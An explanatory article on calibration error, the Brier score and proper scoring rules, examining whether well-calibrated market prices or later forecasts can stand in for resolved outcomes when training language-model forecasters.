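# Calibration error and the use of forecasts and resolved outcomes as estimates of event probabilities

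## Forecasts, outcomes and expected calibration error

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a future event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that a bill passes by June. The record later shows a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it didn't, but nobody observes the probability itself. If it rains, a forecaster who said 70% and one who said 95% both considered rain more likely than not, and that one day's weather can't show whose number was the better estimate.

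In the first half of the twentieth century, meteorologists worried about whether forecasts were good estimates of event probabilities. Researchers who train language models to forecast now have the same concern, as do operators of prediction markets (sites where people bet on events, so that the price of a "yes" share works as a probability). The usual check is calibration, which means that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes that check in one number. Some researchers treat a low ECE as grounds for using forecasts and outcomes interchangeably.

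If someone samples questions fairly and resolves them correctly, each outcome is an unbiased draw from the event's probability, however badly anybody forecast it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is evidence about the forecasts and has no bearing on whether the outcomes are unbiased.

### The event probability

Philosophers disagree about whether a one-off event has a probability. Forecasting researchers use a more modest definition of probability, the chance of the event given what was knowable on a particular day.

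Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, use a question dated December 12, 2023, about whether SpaceX would successfully launch and return a spacecraft from Earth orbit by June 2024. They report that it resolved yes on March 14, 2024, so the resolved outcome is 1. A forecaster may use only information published by the question date. The outcome does not imply that the event's probability in December was 1 or close to 1.

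To show what happens in between, they imagine a single report in February on how the initial tests went. Write π for the chance, seen from December, that the report is good. Write β for the chance of success after a good report and α for the chance after a bad one. The event probability on the question date is then

p = πβ + (1 − π)α

Lee and colleagues call this the "hidden probability" because nobody can observe π, α or β. For example, if π = 0.6, β = 0.8 and α = 0.3, the December probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Suppose the report turns out to be good, a well-informed market trades near 0.80 in February, and the answer in March is yes. The 0.60 was still right for December, and a trader who calls it too low in February is using information that nobody had in December.

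The February price is a later forecast, meaning one that a market or a model makes after the question date and before resolution. If it is accurate, its average over good and bad reports equals the December number (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60), which makes it a tempting substitute.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines its target, the event probability, as the probability of each possible answer given the question, the date and every document available by that date. Documents accumulate, so a question's event probability can change from one date to the next, but the same outcome can be used to score forecasts from every date. The training data can therefore include the same event on several dates, and 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket yield 3,965 pairs of event and date. The paper also distinguishes the probability supported by all the available documents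 from the probability supported by those a forecaster has read. A forecaster who finds three articles and weighs them perfectly may still be far from the event probability because they missed an important fourth article.

### Calibration and ECE

With one question there is no way to check a forecast of 0.7. With several hundred, one can pull out all the 0.7s and count. A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast at probability q happen in a share q of cases, for every q:

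P(Y = 1 | f = q) = q

Here f is the forecast and Y the outcome. A forecast of 0.7 is therefore "calibrated only in aggregate", as Xu et al. (2026) put it in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Under perfect calibration, about 30% of the events forecast at 0.7 resolve no, and this does not make those forecasts mistakes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that materialize, so it cannot be assessed from the forecasts alone.

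The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht) shows a hypothetical curve on which events forecast at 0.5 happen 57% of the time. That point lies above the diagonal because the stated probability was too low. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early table making the same comparison for 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts between 0 and 0.19, and only half of those between 0.80 and 1. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones but greatly overstated the chance of rain in the highest range.

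A reliability diagram leaves out something important, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out: how many forecasts each point stands for. A dramatic gap at 0.9 might rest on four questions. ECE deals with this by weighting. Sort the forecasts into ranges, or bins, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − f_b|

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total, o_b is the share of events in the bin that happened, and f_b is the bin's mean forecast. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced the measure in this form, with ten bins.

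Take 100 forecasts that use just three values.

| Forecast | Questions | Resolved yes | Observed frequency | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.05. This is an average over forty forecasts that match the observed frequency exactly and twenty that miss it by fifteen points. The largest gap in any bin, 0.15 here, is called the maximum calibration error. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. This forecaster was too low at 0.1 and too high at 0.9, and without absolute values those errors would nearly cancel, leaving −0.01.

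*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.043 for Polymarket's prices on 1,265 questions. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had an ECE of 0.093 on the same questions.

Comparing ECE across papers takes some care because the same forecasts can get a different ECE under different binning schemes. Turtel and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts, whereas *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on live questions, uses ten bins of equal width. With few questions, chance alone can also produce differences in ECE.

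A more basic difference is what people put into the formula. Guo and colleagues worked on classifiers that sort images and documents, and their ECE compares a model's confidence in the class it picked with how often the pick was right. On a yes/no question, a 0.1 chance of yes then counts as 0.9 confidence in no. A forecaster might consistently overestimate the chance of yes, so that events forecast at 0.1 happen 5% of the time and events forecast at 0.9 happen 85% of the time. By the definition above, the ECE is 0.05. In the confidence version, both groups fall in the same bin, one right 95% of the time and the other 85%. If the groups are the same size, the bin averages exactly 90% and the ECE is zero. The version that uses the probability of yes is therefore the right one for anyone who wants event probabilities.

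### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

ECE needs a pile of forecasts before it means anything. The Brier score works on one forecast at a time. It is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (f − Y)², which one then averages over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 1 on an event that happens scores 0, the same forecast on an event that doesn't happen scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. (Brier summed over both categories, rain and no rain, so the original scale runs to 2.)

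Brier's complaint was that forecasters had learned to play the scoring systems of the day, forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. The aim was a scheme that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way". A few lines of algebra show how squared error manages it. Let the event probability be p, so that Y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected score of a forecast f is

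E[(f − Y)²] = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²
= f² − 2pf + p
= (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. Only (f − p)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f = p and positive otherwise. So the best report is p, even though the outcome is 0 or 1 and never equals p unless p is itself 0 or 1.

For the December question, where p = 0.60, a forecast of 0.60 has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for a forecast of 0.80 and 0.40 for a forecast of 1. The actual outcome was yes, which reverses the ranking. The forecast of 1 gets a perfect score of 0, while the forecast of 0.60 gets 0.16. Any single result can favor overconfidence in this way. The identity holds for the average over outcomes, which becomes apparent only after a forecaster has answered many questions.

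A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery call the rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. They trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least to Good in 1952. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. For example, absolute error, |f − Y|, has the expected value p + f(1 − 2p), a straight line in f, so whenever p is above one half, the forecaster minimizes the expected error by reporting 1. At p = 0.60, reporting 1 gives an expected error of 0.40, compared with 0.48 for reporting 0.60. Another strictly proper score is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident misses much more heavily.

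The sign convention for scores varies in this literature. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximize, while most of the more recent work treats them as losses to minimize, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). People who train models with the Brier score negate it and call the result a reward.

The Brier score and ECE measure different things. The 100 forecasts in the table have a Brier score of 0.194. If the forecaster had stated the observed frequencies instead (0.15, 0.50 and 0.75), the score would have been 0.1885. Miscalibration accounts for the difference of 0.0055, under 3% of the total, and the rest of the score comes from the mix of yes and no outcomes within each bin. The definitions don't require the two measures to agree, so one forecaster can easily have a better Brier score than another but a worse ECE. Two models trained by Turtel and colleagues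 differ slightly in this way. One has a Brier score of 0.190 and an ECE of 0.062, and the other has 0.192 and 0.054. These differences are small enough to be noise.

### How training uses a score

A strictly proper score is an obvious training signal. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely, can use it directly.

Turtel and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter language model and 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question they drew a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in text and ended with a probability. In one of their setups it did so four times per question. Each of the four forecasts earned a reward of −(f − Y)², and the average of the four served as the baseline. A forecast's reward minus the baseline is its advantage. Training then nudges the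 model toward the text behind positive advantages and away from the text behind negative ones, more strongly the larger the advantage. The model being trained, seen as a source of sampled forecasts, goes by the name of policy. (The standard version of this algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Turtel and colleagues dropped that step here, for reasons that turn out to matter a good deal.)

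Suppose the four sampled forecasts for one question are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event probability is 0.60.

| Sampled forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.255 | +0.245 | −0.055 |
| 0.5 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.025 |
| 0.6 | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.035 |
| 0.8 | +0.195 | −0.305 | −0.005 |

Training pushes hardest toward 0.8 if the answer is yes and toward 0.3 if it is no, yet 0.6 does best in the last column. It still does best after the baseline is subtracted. Ye and colleagues prove that the subtraction keeps the expected direction of the update and only shrinks it, multiplying its size by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of sampled forecasts.

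Each real question resolves only once, so the model is scored on a yes or a no, never both. Turtel and colleagues also showed it each question only once, because repeat passes let it learn the answers. The averaging therefore has to happen across different but similar questions, and some kinds of event provide few of them. Lee and colleagues give the example of US presidential elections, which are hard to call early on and four years apart. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) train a small model to correct the forecasts of larger ones and describe a similar problem. They assume that every question has a true probability, which they cannot observe, and they have one yes or no per question to learn it from. They add the human forecasts on each question as a further source of supervision.

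The training loop can use another value in place of the outcome Y as its label, such as a market price from the question date, a past frequency or a later forecast. For a question that has not resolved yet, Lee and colleagues suggest a later market price, especially one that has moved well away from the original price and is close to 0 or 1. They reason that if the source of the price has a low ECE, the price predicts the outcome about as well as its value implies. They extend the idea to a language model's own later forecast, which could label questions that no market covers, including some too vague ever to resolve, such as whether Covid vaccines will "effectively" prevent the disease. Because an ECE can't be computed on questions that never resolve, it has to come from other questions that did.

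## What low calibration error allows one to infer

Suppose a question dated December is still open in February, and the market price has risen from 0.60 to 0.97. Lee and colleagues propose that 0.97 could serve as the label for a December forecast if the market has a low ECE. They set no thresholds for the ECE, the size of the move or closeness to 0 or 1, and they leave the statistical justification to "empirical data analysis".

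They would also accept a language model's own February forecast, which can draw on two more months of news than its December forecast. The December forecast would give the model no new information. They worry that the February forecast may be noisy, since a model that searches badly can be wrong even about events that have already resolved.

The inference must depend mainly on the ECE condition, because a price can be extreme and have moved recently and still be wrong. But the support from the ECE condition is weaker than it appears.

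### Outcome, forecast and label

Write F for everything knowable on the question date, Y for the outcome and p for the event probability. Then, for fairly sampled and correctly resolved outcomes,

E[Y | F] = p

Calibration, by contrast, is a property of a forecast f:

E[Y | f = q] = q, for every q

The average covers all the questions that received the same forecast, whatever else anyone knew about them. Statisticians call this auto-calibration. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) explains that an auto-calibrated forecast is correct relative to the information in the forecast itself, which is a single number. The forecaster usually had much more information, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) notes that they may have overlooked relevant parts of it. Evaluators settle for this narrow version because, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*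 (2026) explains, they can use it without access to what the forecaster knew.

A label taken from a later forecast m has to meet another requirement. It is unbiased for the question date only if

E[m | F] = p

That is, among questions that looked alike in December, the February labels must average out to the December probability. They do if the February forecast is correct given everything known in February. Call that information G. It contains F plus two months of news, so with m = E[Y | G] the law of iterated expectations gives

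E[m | F] = E[E[Y | G] | F] = E[Y | F] = p

This is why the two possible February prices in the spacecraft example averaged to the December probability. But the derivation assumes that m is correct given all of G, while a low ECE is evidence only that m is about right on average among questions with the same m.

*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) proposes a definition of calibration for repeated forecasts of the same event. Each forecast must equal the event's probability given that forecast and all earlier ones. Wilkinson and Ferro prove that this holds exactly when the sequence of forecasts, with the outcome added at the end, is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value, given the values so far, equals the current one. Calibrating each forecast separately does not guarantee this, because the information behind the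 forecasts also has to accumulate.

The economist William Nordhaus had earlier found a simple way to check repeated forecasts of a single number. Their revisions should average zero and be uncorrelated with one another. In the spacecraft example, the price rises by 0.2 with probability 0.6 and falls by 0.3 with probability 0.4, so the average change is zero. If people can predict which way a price will move next on average, the price doesn't yet reflect everything they know.

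### One price for two kinds of question

Suppose a market trades at 0.7 on every question in February. Half the questions belong to category A, where events happen 90% of the time, and half to category B, where they happen 50% of the time. Anyone could have told the categories apart in December, and nothing else about the questions helped predict the outcomes.

| Category | Event probability in December | February price used as label | Error of the label |
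|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Both together | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Suppose every question is priced at 0.7, and the questions are split equally between category A, where each event has a probability of 0.9, and category B, where each has a probability of 0.5. Exactly 70% of all the events happen, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the price, used as a label for the event's probability, is wrong by 0.2 on every question, and collecting more questions won't reduce that error. A model that learns to match the label will forecast 0.7 in both categories. Individual outcomes are noisier than prices, but they average 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B.

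The martingale check catches this error in some cases. Suppose the December price had been 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B. The prices at each date are then calibrated, but every price in A falls by 0.2 and every price in B rises by 0.2, so the December price predicts the revision perfectly. If the market traded at 0.7 in December too, no price moves and the sequence passes the check. Wilkinson and Ferro say that a forecaster can meet their condition while using only part of the available information, provided the forecaster never drops information already used.

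Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) say in *Beyond calibration* that people often mistake a calibrated classifier's outputs for true probabilities. In their cancer-risk example, among patients with a calibrated risk of 0.6, everyone in one subgroup could have cancer while only 20% of the others do. They also construct a calibrated classifier whose probabilities are wrong for every case, even though they always fall on the correct side of the decision threshold and so give the best possible accuracy.

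Different categories of real prediction markets can have opposite calibration errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) estimates separate corrections for 216 combinations of subject, time to resolution and trade size. Political prices are often too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply. Short-horizon weather contracts may have the opposite error and overstate the favorite's probability. Pooling the two can give a misleadingly low ECE because the errors partly cancel within each price range.

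The correction in that study multiplies the log-odds of the price by a slope, adds an intercept and converts the result back to a probability. For sports markets within a week of resolution, the slopes range from 0.90 to 1.10. With an intercept of zero, a price of 0.70 corresponds to a probability between 0.68 and 0.72, which is close enough for most purposes.

Calibration can depend on how close a contract is to expiry, even within one type of contract. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) examines trades on which team will win basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Prices were well calibrated in the middle of the period before expiry but became sharply miscalibrated as expiry approached. The good calibration in the middle also did not extend to parlays, combined bets that pay only if every part comes true. Both findings count against using later prices as labels, since a price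 near 0 or 1 often comes from shortly before expiry.

### How much error a given ECE leaves room for

In the two-category example ECE missed the error completely. It does limit some other errors, and the limits take only a line or two to derive. Let w_b be the share of forecasts in bin b, and g_b the gap between observed frequency and mean forecast in that bin. The difference between the overall event frequency and the overall average forecast is the weighted sum of the gaps, so

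|Σ w_b g_b| ≤ Σ w_b |g_b| = ECE

If a source has an ECE of 0.04, its forecasts are at most four percentage points too high or too low on average over all its questions. This bound is useful to anyone who needs only the overall average.

For a single bin the guarantee is much looser. No term in the sum can exceed the total, so w_b |g_b| ≤ ECE, and

|g_b| ≤ ECE / w_b

With an ECE of 0.04, the gap in a range that holds a tenth of the forecasts can be as large as 0.4. For example, if 900 of 1,000 forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly, and the other 100 are all at 0.95 but only 55 of those events happen, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Turtel and colleagues' ECE of 0.043 for Polymarket came from ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts, so one bin could have been off by 0.43 if the other nine were perfect, though that pattern is unlikely.

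This matters for labels near 0 and 1 because they may come from a small part of a source's record. If 5% of its forecasts lie above 0.95 and its ECE is 0.02, the bound for that range is again 0.4, and events forecast at 0.97 might happen 57% of the time. A developer should therefore check calibration in the range that will supply the labels instead of the overall ECE.

If the check shows that events priced at 0.97 do happen 97% of the time, event rates can vary much less between hidden categories than they could at 0.7. Only 3% of the events fail to happen, so even if all the failures were in a subgroup containing a tenth of the questions, 70% of the events in that subgroup would still happen. At a price of 0.7, the failures could make up an entire subgroup containing 30% of the questions.

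More generally, suppose a source gives calibrated forecasts of q for a set of events, and a better-informed forecaster gives probabilities for the same events on the same day. The better-informed probabilities average q, and their average distance from q is greatest when each is 0 or 1. That maximum is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.42 for q = 0.7 and 0.058 for q = 0.97. So Lee and colleagues are right that an extreme price is close to the outcome on average if its source is calibrated at the extremes. How the developer chose the questions also affects whether the price is an unbiased label for December.

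### The base-rate forecaster and Murphy's decomposition

A forecaster can reach an ECE of zero without any insight into individual questions. If 41% of the events in some population happen, forecasting 0.41 every time is enough, because all the forecasts fall in one bin and the observed frequency there is 0.41.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 what such a forecaster lacks. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the result in this form:

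Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Write ō for the overall frequency of the event, and o_b and f_b for the observed frequency and the forecast in group b. Then

- reliability = Σ w_b (o_b − f_b)²
- resolution = Σ w_b (o_b − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability measures error, so lower is better. It uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

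Section 1's 100 forecasts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 had an overall event frequency of 0.41, so they can serve as an example.

| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.05 | 0.0055 | 0.0534 | 0.2419 | 0.1940 |
| Same groups, observed frequencies as forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0.0534 | 0.2419 | 0.1885 |
| Always 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2419 | 0.2419 |

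The base-rate forecaster has a better ECE but a much worse Brier score. Someone choosing between the two as a source of labels by ECE alone would pick the base-rate forecaster, even though it uses no information about the individual questions.

Resolution is also harder to obtain than calibration. Zhu and Ebert, in teaching material on forecast verification, note that statistical correction can always improve calibration in principle but can't improve resolution. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the difference with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days has an ECE of 0.25, but these forecasts separate the days perfectly, and a user who notices the pattern can correct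 them.

Siegert warns that the overall frequency is often a poor benchmark, because a slightly less naive forecast would use trends or seasonal patterns. When a later forecast is meant to serve as a label, the natural benchmark is the price on the question date. A February forecast that does no better than the December price adds nothing for the model to learn, even if both beat the base rate.

Even resolution doesn't show how much better anyone could have done. The 0.7 market from the two-category example has a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who distinguishes the categories scores 0.17, and nobody can do better, because no other information helps predict the outcomes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the difference of 0.04 grouping loss, which is the additional loss from giving the same forecast to events with different probabilities. The remaining 0.17 is irreducible. An evaluator who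 sees only prices and outcomes can't tell how much of the 0.21 is grouping loss and how much is irreducible.

They get around this by using other facts about the cases. They take all the cases with roughly the same forecast, divide them into regions by their features and compare how often the event happens in each. If events forecast at 0.7 happen 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, there must be some grouping loss. The calculation gives a lower limit for it, because it doesn't detect variation inside the regions. When they applied this method to pretrained image and language networks, they found grouping loss, notably when the data differed from the training data.

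### Dawid's theorem and the choice of questions

Much of the theory of calibration goes back to *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 article by the statistician Philip Dawid. The article describes a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, learns the next day whether it rained, and revises their probabilities by the rules of probability. An evaluator selects a set of days and compares the average forecast on those days with how often it rained. The evaluator may use any rule that decides whether to include a day using only information available when the forecaster makes that day's forecast. One rule is to take the days with forecasts near 0.3, which gives the ordinary calibration check. Another is to take only days that follow a rainy day.

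Dawid proves that, for every such rule, the forecaster must be certain that the two averages will converge as the number of selected days grows. The limit on the selection rule is essential because an evaluator who could choose days after seeing the weather could choose only dry ones and make any forecaster look poorly calibrated.

That limit is a problem for the filter that Lee and colleagues propose, which uses the February price. The filter is legitimate for testing February forecasts, because a trader in February knows both prices. But using it to choose December questions breaks Dawid's rule, since nobody in December knew which questions would pass.

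Two invented cases show how much this filtering can distort the labels, even with a perfect market. In the first, a report due in January is equally likely to be good or bad. A good report moves the correct probability to 0.98 and a bad one to 0.42, so the correct probability in December is 0.70. The filter keeps only the questions with good reports, so every remaining December forecast receives a label of 0.98.

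In the other case, a favorite is priced at 0.90. By February its price has either risen to 0.98, with probability 11/12, or fallen to 0.02, with probability 1/12, which averages to 0.90. If the filter requires a move of at least 0.2, it keeps only the favorites that fell. The model then learns to forecast 0.02 for events that had a 90% chance.

Every price in these examples is correct, so the ECE is zero at both dates. Using the outcomes of the retained questions instead of their prices would not help, because those outcomes would be biased in the same way. A developer can avoid the bias by deciding in December which questions to include, or by keeping the rejected questions and labeling them with their outcomes once they resolve. In the second case, if the February prices are correct given everything known in February, the mix of prices and outcomes averages out to the December probability.

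Dawid's theorem concerns what forecasters must believe about their own calibration, not whether they are in fact calibrated. A coherent forecaster, meaning one who obeys the laws of probability, must give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, however bad their past forecasts have been. Dawid found this disturbing. He concluded that people should hold their own probabilities as tentatively as they would the output of a statistical system, and revise them when their record shows miscalibration, even though this violates coherence. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, was less troubled by the result because coherence is a mild requirement, met even by someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

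*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reports that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a forecaster who regards the events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if they also consider the events independent. In either case, checking whether the forecaster is calibrated still requires a record of outcomes.

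### Calibration without knowledge of the process

The base-rate forecaster at least has to know the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster can achieve low calibration error without knowing even that. Their paper, *Asymptotic Calibration*, treats forecasting as a game against Nature, who picks the sequence of outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can always win by sending rain whenever the rule gives a forecast below 0.5 and keeping the day dry otherwise, so that every forecast is off by at least a half. Oakes (1985) had made the general point by constructing, for any given rule, a weather process on which it fails. But if the forecaster may randomize, the stated probabilities come as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence.

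*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that a forecaster can achieve low calibration error without understanding the weather. The forecaster may use only a grid of values such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the loss is the weighted average of the squared calibration gaps. If Nature must first announce its strategy, including any randomization but not the random results, the forecaster can compute the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest grid value. Over a long run, the observed frequency at each grid value will lie close to that value, so the loss is small whatever strategy Nature announces. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single randomized strategy keeps the expected loss just as small without any announcement. That strategy needs only the past outcomes and forecasts.

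According to *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Foster and Vohra's method reduces ECE at a rate of T^(−1/3) over T forecasts, even if the history holds no information about the next outcome. Ignoring constants, ECE is about 0.1 after a thousand forecasts and 0.01 after a million. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, Marx and Kuleshov (2024) extend such guarantees to many other forms of calibration, and to outcomes that an adversary picks after seeing the forecast.

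Traders on Polymarket presumably don't follow such a procedure, but the theorem shows that calibration alone doesn't imply that a source has information about the events. It also gives a reason not to reward a model for low ECE alone. Other tests have the same problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after finitely many forecasts and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, some randomized strategy lets a forecaster with no knowledge of the events pass with high probability.

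Comparing scores is more informative. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, because no procedure can drive it to zero when the events are uncertain. They also show that an expert can become calibrated without losing expertise. The simplest method replaces each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the expert gave the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days forecast at 70%, the next forecast of 70% becomes 40%. Over time this lowers the Brier score by at least the expert's mean squared calibration error. A developer can use this method to correct a well-informed but miscalibrated source of labels, but it does not improve the market that always trades at 0.7.

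### Multicalibration

That market needs calibration within each category. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* out of a concern about fairness. In their example, a lender gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the community but still hurt its creditworthy members.

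Their remedy uses a list of groups, which may overlap. A forecaster is multicalibrated for the list if, within every group and at every forecast value, the average event probability is within a small tolerance α of the forecast. (The formal definition exempts a small fraction of cases.) If A and B are on the list, a price of 0.7 fails in both, and the price would have to be close to 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B.

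Multicalibration repairs the inference about labels for a simple reason. Let S be a group of questions that someone could have picked out in December. Outcomes in S average the same as event probabilities in S, so

E[m − p | S] = E[m − Y | S]

The left side is the average error of the label, which involves the unobservable p. The right side is the average difference between label and outcome, which anybody can compute once the questions resolve. In category A it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. If m is multicalibrated, this difference is at most about α in every group on the list. The label is equally accurate on average whether the forecaster achieved this through insight or through a procedure like Foster and Vohra's.

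The equation requires S to be chosen in December. Multicalibration does not rule out the error caused by a filter that uses February prices. In the January report example, the retained questions have labels of 0.98 and their events happen 98% of the time, so they pass the check in any category where the same pattern holds, even though the events' December probability was 0.70.

A developer who doesn't know which categories matter can bring in a second forecaster. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) studies forecasts that remain correct given what other forecasters say:

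P(Y = 1 | p₁, …, p_k) = p₁

Suppose a rival forecasts 0.9 for questions in category A and 0.5 for those in category B. Among the questions where the market trades at 0.7 and the rival forecasts 0.9, events happen 90% of the time. The market therefore fails the test, which doesn't require anyone to specify the categories.

There is no complete list of groups to check. In an example from Foster and Vohra, the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and two wet days while the forecast chance of rain stays at 0.5. That forecast matches the frequency of rain over all days, over odd-numbered days and over even-numbered days, but rain always follows two dry days. At the other extreme, conditioning on everything known in December would put nearly every question in its own group. Dawid, in a related doubt about "true" probabilities, questioned whether anyone could select days alike in all relevant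 respects, or get different forecasters to agree on the selection.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that calibration within every subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide. They therefore require it only for groups that a limited computation can identify from the data, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes. For groups above a minimum size, their algorithm learns a multicalibrated forecaster from outcomes alone, by repeated corrections. Another version makes an existing forecaster multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy, measured by squared distance from the event probabilities.

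Multicalibration becomes harder as the list of groups grows or includes smaller groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that learning a multicalibrated forecaster is in general as hard as a standard learning problem, finding a rule that beats chance when no rule fits the data perfectly. Their simplest upper bound on the number of outcomes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, divided by α⁶γ⁶, where α is the tolerance and γ is the share of the population in the smallest group. Halving either α or γ therefore multiplies the bound by 64. They improve on this bound, which is a worst-case guarantee and far above the number of outcomes needed to check two known categories.

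## How many resolved questions it takes to measure calibration error

The 100 forecasts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the earlier example had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05, which by itself is no evidence of miscalibration. If the forecaster had been perfectly calibrated, events forecast at 0.1 would really have had a 10% chance, and likewise for the other two values. But with only 40, 40 and 20 questions at the three values, luck alone would still have produced an ECE of about 0.05 on average.

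The limits that ECE puts on a source's errors depend on its true calibration error. A finite set of questions gives only an estimate of that error, and the estimate is usually too high for a good forecaster.

### Why a calibrated forecaster gets a positive ECE

Take a bin with n forecasts of p, and suppose each event independently has probability p. The observed frequency o then averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The gap o − p averages zero, but ECE uses its absolute value, which can't be negative. For a roughly normal quantity, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. So

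E|o − p| ≈ 0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, a bin of 100 forecasts near 0.5 has an expected absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency of about 0.8 times the standard error of 0.05, or 0.04. The expected ECE across ten such bins is also about 0.04, because ECE averages their absolute gaps.

Ten equal bins would each hold about 126 of the 1,265 Polymarket questions in Turtel and colleagues' test set. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, √(p(1 − p)) averages about 0.39, and the noise floor (the ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect) is about 0.028. This illustrative calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and real market prices may bunch near 0 and 1, which would lower the floor. Under the same assumptions, a perfectly calibrated source would score above 0.04 about one time in twenty. Polymarket's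 ECE of 0.043 is therefore weak evidence of real miscalibration and a poor estimate of its size.

Subtracting the floor from the measured ECE doesn't give the real error, because noise and real error don't simply add. The table shows how they combine in ten bins of 100 forecasts near 0.5 when every bin has a true gap of the same size.

| True gap in every bin | Average measured ECE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 |
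| 0.02 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 |

A true error of two points raises the average ECE by only 0.003, while a calibrated forecaster's ECE has a standard deviation of about 0.01 across sets of 1,000 questions. Nobody could detect a two-point error from the ECE on one such set. When the true error is ten points, the ECE has almost no bias.

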